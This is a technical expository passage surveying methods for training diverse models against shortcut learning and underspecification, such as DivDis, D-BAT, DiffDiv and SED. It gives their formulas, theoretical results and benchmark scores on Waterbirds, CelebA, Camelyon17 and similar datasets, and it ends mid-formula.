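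*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes networks trained on data in which several features, including color, predicted the label equally well. Across ten sets of initial weights, the networks favored the features in the same order, with a strong preference for color. On photographs of faces, they tended to rely on skin color. Someone who saw only the ten matching networks could easily mistake their shared preference for something the labels required.

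In the BERT experiments, all 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on the passive sentences. In their work on HANS, McCoy and colleagues had added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the additions. The near-optimal set for MNLI therefore includes a model that handles these sentences, although none of the 100 runs came close to producing one. The low scores do not necessarily reflect a structural failure or a limit of the architecture.

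The share of runs that follow a rule also doesn't give the probability that the rule is the intended one. Average accuracy on the swapped sentences was 19%, so a majority vote among the 100 models would usually have favored the shortcut. More seeds would have given a better estimate of how often BERT learns each rule, but they would not have made the intended rule more common, and finding that rule took a change to the training itself.

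## Training models to disagree on purpose, 2021 to 2022

The 100 BERT models failed to different degrees, but on some data every training run learns the same shortcut. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such a case by stacking a handwritten digit (0 or 1) and a photograph (of a car or a truck) in one image. In all 50,000 training images, zeros came with cars and ones with trucks, so the digit alone predicted the label perfectly and the photograph did almost as well. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images hardly changed the classifiers' outputs, but shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the labels.

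A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, so they were not too hard to learn from. The researchers call networks' preference for simple features simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. In their artificial data, networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones that predicted the label equally well. In another test, networks relied on a simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy, although each complex one allowed 100%.

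Averaging several independently trained networks did not fix this. Each of them relied on the simplest feature, so the average did too.

The simplest rule that fits the training data is often the wrong one. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues that the more complex a task is, the more likely the data is to contain an accidental pattern simpler than the rule the model is supposed to learn. In 2021 and 2022, three research groups therefore trained models with a penalty for duplicating one another.

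These methods all fit a two-stage scheme that Lee and colleagues set out. Diversification trains several models that fit the labeled data but differ on other inputs. Disambiguation then chooses among them using further information, such as a few labels. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the difference between two models.

### Models that respond to different parts of the input

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues compare the models' input gradients. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists how quickly the output of model f changes as each number in the input x changes, such as the brightness of each pixel. Suppose one classifier uses only the digit and another uses only the photograph. Wherever one gradient has a nonzero entry, the other has a zero, so their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is zero. Two copies of the same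 classifier have a large dot product. The researchers train all the models together to minimize

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ Σ_{i<j} ∇f_i(x) · ∇f_j(x),

where L is the ordinary loss on the labeled data and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. During training, each of the four tiles predicts the label. Each of four test sets keeps one tile predictive and randomizes the other three, so a model's scores show which tiles it uses. Models trained the ordinary way score 99.8% on the handwritten digits and about 50%, or chance, on the house numbers and vehicles.

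The gradient penalty produced models that used the other tiles, but only when many models were trained. In a comparison from *Predicting is not Understanding*, the best of 8 models scored 53.5% on house numbers and the best of 128 scored 84.9%. For cars and trucks, the scores were 50.5% and 61.5%. A model trained directly on the vehicle test task reached only 68.6%, so 61.5% is better than it looks. Reporting the best model for each tile assumes that somebody can already tell which model to use.

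This many models are needed because two models' gradients can differ even when both models use the same feature. For example, one model can rely on a single pixel of the digit and another on the pixel next to it. Their gradients are then orthogonal (their dot product is zero), but both models still classify by the digit. Images of the gradients showed that many models had learned to rely on one or a few isolated pixels.

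*Predicting is not Understanding*, by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, tries to rule out such solutions. It replaces the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

L_indep = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² |∇f₂|²).

This has a statistical justification. Adding a little random noise to an image slightly changes both models' outputs. The mutual information between the outputs measures how much one reveals about the other. For very small noise, it equals −½ ln(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are orthogonal.

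The other addition concerns which changes to an image matter. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all grids, called the data manifold. Two models can have orthogonal gradients because they respond differently to changes that never occur in natural images, and still give the same answer to every real picture. The researchers therefore used unlabeled images to learn how real pictures vary. Let proj(∇f) be the part of the gradient that lies along those variations. They penalize the rest of it:

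L_manifold = |proj(∇f) − ∇f|².

With eight models, the best scores on the four tiles averaged 76.2%, compared with 63.0% for the squared-cosine penalty alone. The researchers then dropped both penalties and trained each model further on the pixels to which it was more sensitive than the other models. This raised the average to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% of models trained directly on the test tasks. However, the unlabeled images included the new combinations of tiles, so the method used the kind of input on which the rules conflict.

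They also tried the method on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumors. They kept the features of an existing network fixed and trained only new classifiers on top of them. On images from a new hospital, an ordinary classifier scored 68.4% and the best of 12 diversified ones scored 82.5%. The network had therefore already extracted useful information that its own classifier did not use. But the best classifier for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, so choosing one would require labels from each hospital. Fewer than 1,000 labeled images were enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly.

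The researchers suggest that the number of models that can satisfy all the constraints could indicate how underspecified a task is. When they trained too many models at once, some failed to fit the labels, but they left a proper test of the idea to later work.

### Heads that give different answers

Lee and colleagues compare the models' answers instead of their gradients. Their method, DivDis, needs labeled source data, such as the cows on grass and camels on sand, and unlabeled target data from the new setting. The target data should include pictures like a cow on sand.

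A single network, the backbone, turns each picture into a list of features. Several heads, usually two, turn these features into answers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled source pictures and compute the cross-entropy of each head. For one picture, this is −ln of the probability that the head gives to the correct label, so it is low when the head fits the labels.
2. Take a batch of unlabeled target pictures and compute the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads.
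3. Compute a regularizer, an extra penalty that is high if a head gives one answer much more often than expected.
4. Adjust the weights of the heads and the backbone to reduce a weighted sum of these three quantities.

The mutual information between heads 1 and 2 is

I = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of target pictures on which head 1 answers a and head 2 answers b, and p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head separately. The heads output probabilities, so the method averages those instead of counting answers.

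The regularizer is necessary because a head that answers "cow" to every target picture has zero mutual information with any other head. It compares each head's answers on the target data with an expected share q(a) of each label:

R_i = Σ_a p_i(a) ln [p_i(a) / q(a)].

The whole objective is

Σ_i L_i + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I_{ij} + λ₂ Σ_i R_i,

where L_i is the cross-entropy of head i. The researchers usually take q from the source labels, and report that the results don't depend much on it.

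In a simple experiment with points on a plane, both heads first learned nearly the same rule and later diverged. When each head was restricted to a straight boundary, 20 heads together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the labels.

### Why the opposite answer is not a second idea

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The mix rate, which is the share of target inputs on which the two competing concepts give different answers, is then 50%. If the first head classifies by animal, the second head could follow any of these rules:

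| Second head's rule | Fits the training labels? | Pictures on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | yes | 0% | 0.69 |
| "Cow" if there is a cow or grass | yes | 25% | 0.22 |
| "Cow" only if there is a cow on grass | yes | 25% | 0.22 |
| Background | yes | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of the first head | no | 100% | 0.69 |

If the second head follows the background, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs on a quarter of the pictures. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so every term in the sum is ¼ ln[¼ / (½ × ½)] = 0. If both heads follow the animal, only two pairs of answers occur, each on half of the pictures. The mutual information is then 2 × ½ ln[½ / (½ × ½)] = ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two possible answers.

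A head that always gives the opposite answer also scores ln 2, even though it disagrees on every picture. This is deliberate, because such a head still depends entirely on the animal, and anyone who knows the first head's answer can work out the second. It doesn't show that the background might matter.

The opposite rule also gets the cows on grass wrong, so the labels rule it out. But a network could detect whether a picture comes from the source or target data and reverse its answer only on the target data. It would then fit every label and disagree on every target picture without learning anything new about cows or camels.

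In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) object that minimizing mutual information can also penalize the pair of rules a developer wants. If the target data contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule and the background rule always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is ln 2. In a version of this problem with points on a plane, the researchers fixed one classifier with a horizontal boundary. Maximizing disagreement with it selected the correct vertical boundary, but minimizing mutual information selected a diagonal one.

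The objection is right for a mix rate of 100%, but it doesn't apply to the table above, where the familiar pictures make the two rules independent. Still, mutual information favors disagreement on about half of the target data when the answers are evenly balanced. A later method, ACE, is designed to avoid depending on this.

### Choosing a head

After diversification, Lee and colleagues rank the target inputs by how much the heads' answers differ, ask for labels on the most disputed ones, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. Active learning also uses labels to eliminate hypotheses, but here training has already narrowed them to about two.

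Labels on randomly chosen target inputs also work, but many of them are wasted on inputs where the heads agree. For N heads, let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. The researchers prove that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 35 labels. If the difference is only 10 points, it takes almost 900, although choosing wrongly then does less harm. The size of the network doesn't matter.

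A person can sometimes choose the right head without any labels from the target data. On the images that combine a digit with a photograph, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Maps of the image regions that influenced each head showed this even on a training image, where both heads gave the same answer. Someone who knew that the label was meant to describe the photograph could pick the right head from these maps. One label on an image where the heads disagreed was also enough to identify it.

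As with active learning, none of this helps if the intended rule is not on the list.

### Results with complete correlation

Waterbirds is a standard set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 240 show a water bird on land or a land bird on water. Lee and colleagues removed these so that bird type and background were completely correlated, and did the same with photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and with the sentence pairs of MNLI. The unlabeled target data still contained the missing combinations. The scores below are worst-group accuracies, meaning accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that a model handles worst. The "earlier methods" column shows the better of two existing methods, JTT and Group DRO.

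| Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Earlier methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

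DivDis's advantage over earlier methods is less impressive than it looks. Those methods give extra weight to groups or examples that a model handles badly, so they need training examples that contradict the shortcut, and here there are none. They also don't use the unlabeled target data that DivDis uses. On the wavy-hair task, ordinary training did fairly well and DivDis did worse.

A better test of diversification is to train two ordinary models independently and then use labels to choose between them in the same way. On the birds, this scored 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis, so almost all of the gain came from making the heads differ. The researchers' own implementation of the gradient penalty from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* scored 33.4%, but they used only two models, and that method was designed for many more.

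They also measured how many labels the methods need. On the bird task and one of the celebrity tasks, DivDis did better with 4 labeled target pictures than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the labeled pictures to the training data, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer of an ordinary network. Again, part of the advantage comes from the unlabeled pictures, which show DivDis the unfamiliar combinations before anybody labels one, though such pictures are often much cheaper than labels.

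On the original Waterbirds data, which includes the 240 exceptions, DivDis beat JTT only when the researchers chose the training settings without group labels, which record each picture's bird and background. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the labels and 62.5% without them, while DivDis's was 85.6% with them and 81.0% without. On the original celebrity data, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without group labels, while JTT scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without.

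The results on medical images are mixed. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabeled images. The chest X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients in the data already had a chest drain, a thin tube used in treatment, so a model could detect the tube instead. DivDis improved the score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a small gain on the patients who matter most, since they have not yet been treated.

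Four heads did better than two on the four-tile collages, scoring 75.1% instead of 66.5% on house numbers. Even with the right number of heads, DivDis barely learned the most difficult tile, cars and trucks, where it scored 53.4%. The gradient method reached 58.4% on that tile with 16 separate models. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the images, their implementation of the gradient method learned only the handwritten digits, but DivDis was much less affected. They think this is because a larger image gives the gradients more ways to differ, while the number of possible answers stays the same.

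### Preparing for the worst case

Pagliardini and colleagues reached a similar method by asking how badly an ordinary model could do in a new setting. Let h₁ be the ordinary model and h* the correct rule for the new inputs. Let D(h, g) be the share of new inputs on which two rules h and g disagree, so the error rate of h₁ in the new setting is D(h₁, h*). Nobody can measure this without labels. But suppose that h* also fits the training data. Then it belongs to the set H of all rules that do, and

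D(h₁, h*) ≤ max_{h in H} D(h₁, h).

A developer can find the right-hand side without new labels by looking for the rule that fits the training data and disagrees with h₁ as much as possible on the new inputs.

If h₁ classifies the four equal groups of cow and camel pictures by background, the rule that disagrees with it most is the animal rule. The two disagree on 50% of the pictures, which is also h₁'s error rate. If h₁ classifies by animal instead, the bound is still 50%, but h₁ makes no errors. The bound is therefore the highest error rate h₁ could have given the labels, and its actual error rate may be lower. For a learned value, the bound would be the largest share of new situations in which another value that fits the same examples gives a different verdict.

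The result is less reliable in practice than the inequality suggests. Training a network only approximates the maximum, so it can miss a rule that disagrees more. Finding a second model that disagrees on 10% of new inputs therefore doesn't prove that the first model's error is below 10%. The argument also assumes that h* is in H, the same realizability assumption that limited the earlier proposals.

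The method, called D-BAT (diversity by disagreement training), trains the models in sequence. The first is an ordinary model, which the researchers then keep fixed. The second minimizes

L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂),

where L is the loss on the labeled data, A is a penalty for agreement on unlabeled inputs, and α sets its weight. For two possible answers, 0 and 1, the penalty on one input is

A = −ln [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)].

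The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer independently from its own probabilities. For example, if both models give "cow" a probability of 90%, the chance of disagreement is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model lowers its probability to 10%, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A third model would have to disagree with the first two, and so on.

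The researchers also tried training the models at the same time. This was less stable, tended to produce more complicated rules, and could lose the simplest rule altogether. They wanted to keep that rule because nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong.

The paper includes a proof that the method works in a small case. Two features, such as color and shape, each take the value 0 or 1 and always equal the label in training. The first model uses only color. If the unlabeled inputs are the two combinations in which color and shape differ, the second model must give the opposite answer to the first model on both. The training labels determine its answers on the other two combinations, so its answers match shape on all four. The proof requires unlabeled data that combines the features in ways not seen in training.

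### Does it transfer to other data?

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of models in two situations, one where the unlabeled data resembled the test data and one where they came from a different source, as they might if a developer doesn't know exactly what data a system will be used on. The table gives the better model's accuracy on the test data.

| Data | Ordinary model | D-BAT, unlabeled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabeled data |
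|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with matching colors | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Household objects | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The first three data sets have complete correlation. Each digit always has the same color in training, unlike in the colored digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, so this is underspecification rather than a structural failure. The test with other unlabeled data used only the digits 0 to 4, on which an ordinary model scored 27.1%. Unlabeled images of the digits 5 to 9 in random colors were enough for the second model to learn shapes.

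Transfer varied across the datasets. In the vehicle task, which was to tell cars from trucks, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above chance, when the other unlabeled images combined digits with photographs of things like frogs and cats. On Camelyon17, most of the gain remained with images from a different hospital. On the household objects, which came from drawings, product photographs and ordinary photographs, the improvement for a single model was within the noise in the first test. There was no improvement in the second, where it and an ordinary model both scored 51.7%.

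These figures also depend on labels that a developer might not have. The researchers chose the better model by its accuracy on labeled validation data, and for the first three data sets, the shortcut was already randomized in that data.

Even if nobody chooses between the models, their disagreement can serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. In one D-BAT experiment, researchers trained groups of four models to recognize five types of object, with images of five other types as unlabeled data. They then tested the groups on a different collection of unfamiliar images. Ordinary groups often gave one of the five familiar answers a probability above 90%, while most of the probabilities from the D-BAT groups were below 70%. On familiar images, the D-BAT groups were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary groups. Their lower confidence on unfamiliar images resembles the ⊥ ("I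 don't know") output in KWIK learning, but without its guarantee.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unlabeled data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can recognize them and reverse its answers on them, as in the cow and camel example. Larger networks do this more easily, so they needed a lower weight on the disagreement penalty. The best value of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Too much weight can also hurt when the first model is already right about the new inputs, because the second model can then disagree only by making mistakes. Later studies confirmed that these methods' results depend heavily on the target data and the network's architecture.

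## What the disagreement methods depend on, 2023 to 2024

DivDis and D-BAT did well in their own papers, partly because the unlabeled data suited them. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the unlabeled data, the network or the number of models changes. They describe unlabeled data by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. The mix rate is one minus this ratio.

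These methods also assume that someone can always pick the best of the trained models. A low score in their experiments therefore means that none of the models learned the intended rule, and extra labels for choosing among them could not have helped.

### Each method has its own best mix rate

Their simplest task uses points in a square. The intended rule classifies points by whether they lie in the right half, and the shortcut classifies them by whether they lie in the lower half. The training points come only from the top left and bottom right quarters, where the two rules agree. Every hypothesis is a straight boundary through the center. The first model has learned the shortcut and stays fixed, and the second model must differ from it. For a fair comparison with D-BAT, the researchers used a version of DivDis that also trains one model at a time.

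Their Proposition 1 gives the second model that each method should produce:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The intended rule | A diagonal boundary between the two rules |
| 50% | The opposite of the shortcut, which gets the training points wrong | The intended rule |

At a mix rate of 100%, all the unlabeled points lie in the two unfamiliar quarters. D-BAT penalizes every agreement, so the second model must disagree with the first on all of these points, and only the intended rule does this while also fitting the labels. DivDis rewards independent predictions, which here means disagreement on half of the points, so its boundary is a diagonal that cuts each unfamiliar quarter in two, as Pagliardini and colleagues had already observed.

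At 50%, the unlabeled points cover the whole square. The intended rule and the shortcut disagree on exactly half of them, as DivDis requires. But D-BAT also penalizes agreement in the quarters covered by the labeled data, where the models must agree to fit the labels.

Between these two cases, the boundary from sequential DivDis leans away from the correct vertical line by an angle of

arctan(2 − 1/m),

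where m is the mix rate. At m = 0.75 this is about 34 degrees, and the second model misclassifies a third of the points in the unfamiliar quarters. At m = 1 it misclassifies half of them, so it does no better there than guessing.

The D-BAT result at 50% is less certain than the table suggests. The proof assumes that models give only probabilities of 0 and 1, which makes the penalty for a single agreement infinite. But under cross-entropy, a confident mistake on a training point also incurs infinite loss, so the proof doesn't establish which outweighs the other. In experiments with ordinary probabilities, the second model did reverse the shortcut when the agreement penalty was weighted heavily enough.

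Benoit and colleagues then tested the methods on the images that combine a digit with a car or truck. Each method did best at the mix rate the proposition predicts for it, and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other mix rates. Digits combined with clothing gave the same pattern. The pattern remained when they chose the best penalty weight for each mix rate.

The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize hair color and the shortcut was gender:

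| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at its predicted mix rate, but switching between 50% and 100% changes its accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy drops more at 0%, where the unlabeled photographs contain no conflict between hair color and gender. So the 30-point figure may reflect the artificial collages more than realistic data, and having some conflicting inputs seems more important than having exactly the right share of them.

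A developer who doesn't know which rules are competing can't easily measure the mix rate. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and combining the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate. ACE, a later method, was designed to be less sensitive to the mix rate.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

With q possible answers, N new inputs can be labeled in q^N ways, and a large enough network can produce any of these labelings while still fitting the training data. With two answers and 100 inputs, there are about 10^30 labelings. Two or three models can't cover that many, even if they disagree as much as possible.

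More precisely, for N new inputs with two possible answers each, there is a set of 2N − 1 labelings in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is correct on more than half (Proposition 2).

For example, suppose there are four new inputs and the correct answers are 0000. These seven labelings satisfy the proposition:

| Labeling | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 0 of 4 |
| 0101 | 2 of 4 |
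| 1010 | 2 of 4 |
| 0011 | 2 of 4 |
| 1100 | 2 of 4 |
| 0110 | 2 of 4 |
| 1001 | 2 of 4 |

The labelings 0101 and 0011 agree on the first and last inputs, and 0101 and 1010 agree on none. A developer whose seven models gave these answers would see a lot of disagreement, but even the best model would be no more accurate than random guessing.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code. It starts with the two labelings of a single input, 0 and 1. Each doubling of the number of inputs turns every labeling into two new ones, the labeling repeated and the labeling followed by its opposite. This turns 0 into 00 and 01, and 1 into 11 and 10. Doubling again gives the seven labelings above and the correct one, 0000. After 20 doublings there are about a million inputs and two million labelings. If the correct answers aren't all zeros, flipping the same positions in every labeling makes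 one of them correct without changing how often any two agree. A similar result holds when the number of possible answers is a prime q, with 1/q in place of one half.

The proposition shows that such a useless set exists, but not that training would ever produce it. Training a real network doesn't produce a random labeling from all those that fit the training data, and DivDis and D-BAT often found a good rule with only two models. Something besides the disagreement penalty must explain this, and Benoit and colleagues argue that it was the network's inductive bias.

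### The alternatives come from the learner

To test this, they measured how easily a network can learn each hypothesis. They used each hypothesis to label a set of images, trained two new networks on those labels, and checked how often the two agreed on other images. If networks of this kind learn the hypothesis easily, the two should mostly agree.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with its ten categories divided into two groups of five. The intended rule had an agreement score of 0.83, and a rule with random answers outside the training data scored 0.63. The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were about as easy for a network to learn as the intended rule. But they were the wrong rules, and their accuracy on new images was only 60.1% and 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

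The choice of network and pretraining also made a large difference. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations on two tasks, four of which follow. The bird scores are worst-group accuracies when bird and background are completely correlated, and the object scores are average accuracies over 65 categories of household objects. ViT stands for vision transformer, a different type of network from ResNet-50.

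| Network and pretraining | Birds: ordinary | Birds: D-BAT | Birds: DivDis | Objects: ordinary | Objects: D-BAT | Objects: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

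Using the second-best combination instead of the best one lowered scores by 10 to 21 points, depending on the task and method. On the household objects, this drop tells us little about diversification, because the best network was already far ahead with ordinary training. The bird results are more informative. With labeled pretraining, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer had similar scores after ordinary training, but DivDis raised the first to 70.5% and lowered the second to 22.7%. A developer could not have predicted this from the ordinary models. ImageNet accuracy was no guide either, since the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy was never the best choice in these tests.

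Changing only the unlabeled data can even change which network works best. To show this, the researchers used two artificial rules, or shortcuts, for dividing up the CIFAR-10 photographs. One was easier to learn for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of network, and the other was easier for a ResNet-18. They kept only training images on which both shortcuts agreed with the intended rule, so each network's first model would learn the shortcut that was easier for it. Then they built two sets of unlabeled images. In each set, one shortcut was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

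| Unlabeled images | MLP with D-BAT | ResNet-18 with D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's shortcut is always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The reversal happens because a set of unlabeled data has a separate mix rate for each shortcut. D-BAT works best at 100%, and in each row only one network's shortcut has that mix rate. A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed a weaker version of the same reversal. The experiment shows that a developer can't judge a set of unlabeled data without knowing what the first model learned. Benoit and colleagues built these data sets to produce the effect and tested only D-BAT, so their results don't establish how often such reversals happen by accident.

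Training more models didn't help. The researchers increased the number of hypotheses from two to five, using the second-best network for each task and method. On the birds, the best D-BAT model stayed at 57.1%, and DivDis fell from 49.4% to 48.4%. The changes on the household objects were also small. The accuracy of DivDis fell with as many as 64 heads, possibly because the penalty averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to optimize.

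Two hypotheses are not always enough. Lee and colleagues got better results with four heads than with two on the four-tile collages. The bird data, by contrast, have only two obvious features, so a third model may have nothing else sensible to learn.

These experiments suggest that a disagreement penalty steers training toward another rule that the network could already learn easily. Whether that is a rule people care about depends on the network, its pretraining and the unlabeled data. The same would apply to a value learned from examples. If two models extended that value differently, that would be evidence that the examples are ambiguous, but failing to find a second extension could just mean that the network doesn't learn it easily.

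### Generating the unfamiliar inputs

Unlabeled data in which the competing rules conflict can be hard to collect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffDiv, a method that tries to generate such data with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. The researchers trained theirs on images in which several features were completely correlated, and it still produced some combinations absent from the training images, such as a heart in a color that no training heart had.

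The results depend on how long the diffusion model is trained. Early in training, many of the generated images show new combinations but look little like the real data. The images look right late in training, but most of them repeat the familiar combinations. The researchers therefore used models from the useful period in between, after 100, 800 or 1,200 passes through the data, depending on the data set.

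They then trained groups of 100 classifiers to fit the real labels and disagree on 3,000 generated images. For comparison, they trained other groups to disagree on real images with the missing combinations. Without a disagreement penalty, all 100 classifiers relied on the same shortcut. The table shows how many did not rely on it under the most successful of five penalties, along with the group's average accuracy on familiar data.

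| Data and shortcut | Accuracy without penalty | Left the shortcut, real images | Accuracy, real images | Left the shortcut, generated images | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, color | 100% | 16% | 73% | 11% | 79% |
| Faces, ethnicity | 92% | 38% | 85% | 23% | 82% |
| Celebrities, pale skin | 86% | 14% | 72% | 9% | 65% |

The generated images worked about two-thirds as well as real ones by this measure, which is encouraging for a method that doesn't need new data. But the drop in accuracy means that many of these classifiers no longer fit the training data, which is a serious problem. The averages cover all 100 classifiers, so they don't show how well the few that avoided the shortcut fit the data. With the mutual-information penalty from DivDis, accuracy on the celebrities didn't fall, but no classifier avoided the shortcut.

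Scimeca and colleagues also report that the groups' answers were nearly as diverse with generated images as with real ones, usually within 5%. On the faces, though, fewer classifiers switched to another feature, so diverse answers are an unreliable sign that models have learned different rules. The method also still needed some real unfamiliar data, which the researchers used to choose the weight of each penalty.

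### Disagreeing on difficult training examples

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid separate unlabeled data altogether. Their method, SED, trains models to disagree on the training examples that they find hardest. In each batch, the disagreement penalty for an example has the weight

loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)².

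Suppose the average loss is 0.5. An example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when the average might be 4, an example with a loss of 8, twice the average, gets a weight of only 0.5. This keeps the penalty small until the models are good enough for their mistakes to be informative.

SED is also much faster than comparing every pair of models because it compares only one random pair per batch. The researchers trained only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. With five models, a pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took 53 seconds, compared with 585 seconds when they compared all the pairs.

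SED improved accuracy when the researchers averaged the models' predictions. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, 50 SED models reached 53.8%, compared with 48.5% for 50 models that differed only in their training settings. However, the best single SED model was only about as good as the best one from such a group. That comparison matters more than the average to someone trying to find a model that has learned the intended rule.

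The researchers also used disagreement between the models to detect unfamiliar images. For an image x, their score is

(1/C) Σ_c max_m p_m(c | x),

where C is the number of categories and p_m(c | x) is the probability that model m gives to category c. If every model is certain of its answer, this is the number of different answers divided by C. SED had the best detection results with this score, but the version that was best at detecting corrupted photographs had an accuracy of 1% on ordinary ones. Its five models gave five different answers to practically every image. Another version, which was best at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, kept an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with about 85% for ordinary models.

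On the original Waterbirds data, the best of four SED models had a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training and 87.2% for DivDis. A model that relies on the background gets the 240 exceptions wrong, so SED gives them a high weight. If the background always matched the bird, there would be no exceptions, and the hardest examples would be blurred, unusual or mislabeled pictures. SED therefore seems better suited to data with a few exceptions to the shortcut than to data in which both rules fit every label.

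Another possibility is to use the inputs a system receives after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to unlabeled inputs as they arrive, usually by making its answers more confident. Adaptation is underspecified too. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the same model to blurred photographs with five different seeds. All five versions ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. When they adapted several versions together, with a penalty for being too similar, and averaged the answers, accuracy improved by 1 to 4 points in various tests. This could make a deployed system more reliable, but it can't warn anyone before deployment.

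### Searching around one trained model

Retraining a network many times is expensive, so Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, look for other members of the near-optimal set by modifying a model that has already been trained. They leave its weights alone and add small layers that rescale and shift its internal signals:

h → γ(z)h + β(z), with γ(z) = 1 + tanh(zW_γ) and β(z) = tanh(zW_β).

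Here h is a signal inside the network, W_γ and W_β are fixed random matrices, and z is a short list of numbers that controls all the added layers. Setting z to zero gives the original model, and every other z gives a variant of it.

The search works like selective breeding. The program tries a batch of random values of z, scores the resulting variants, and draws the next batch from closer to the best ones. The score is

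D(z) · exp(−Δ² / 2ε²),

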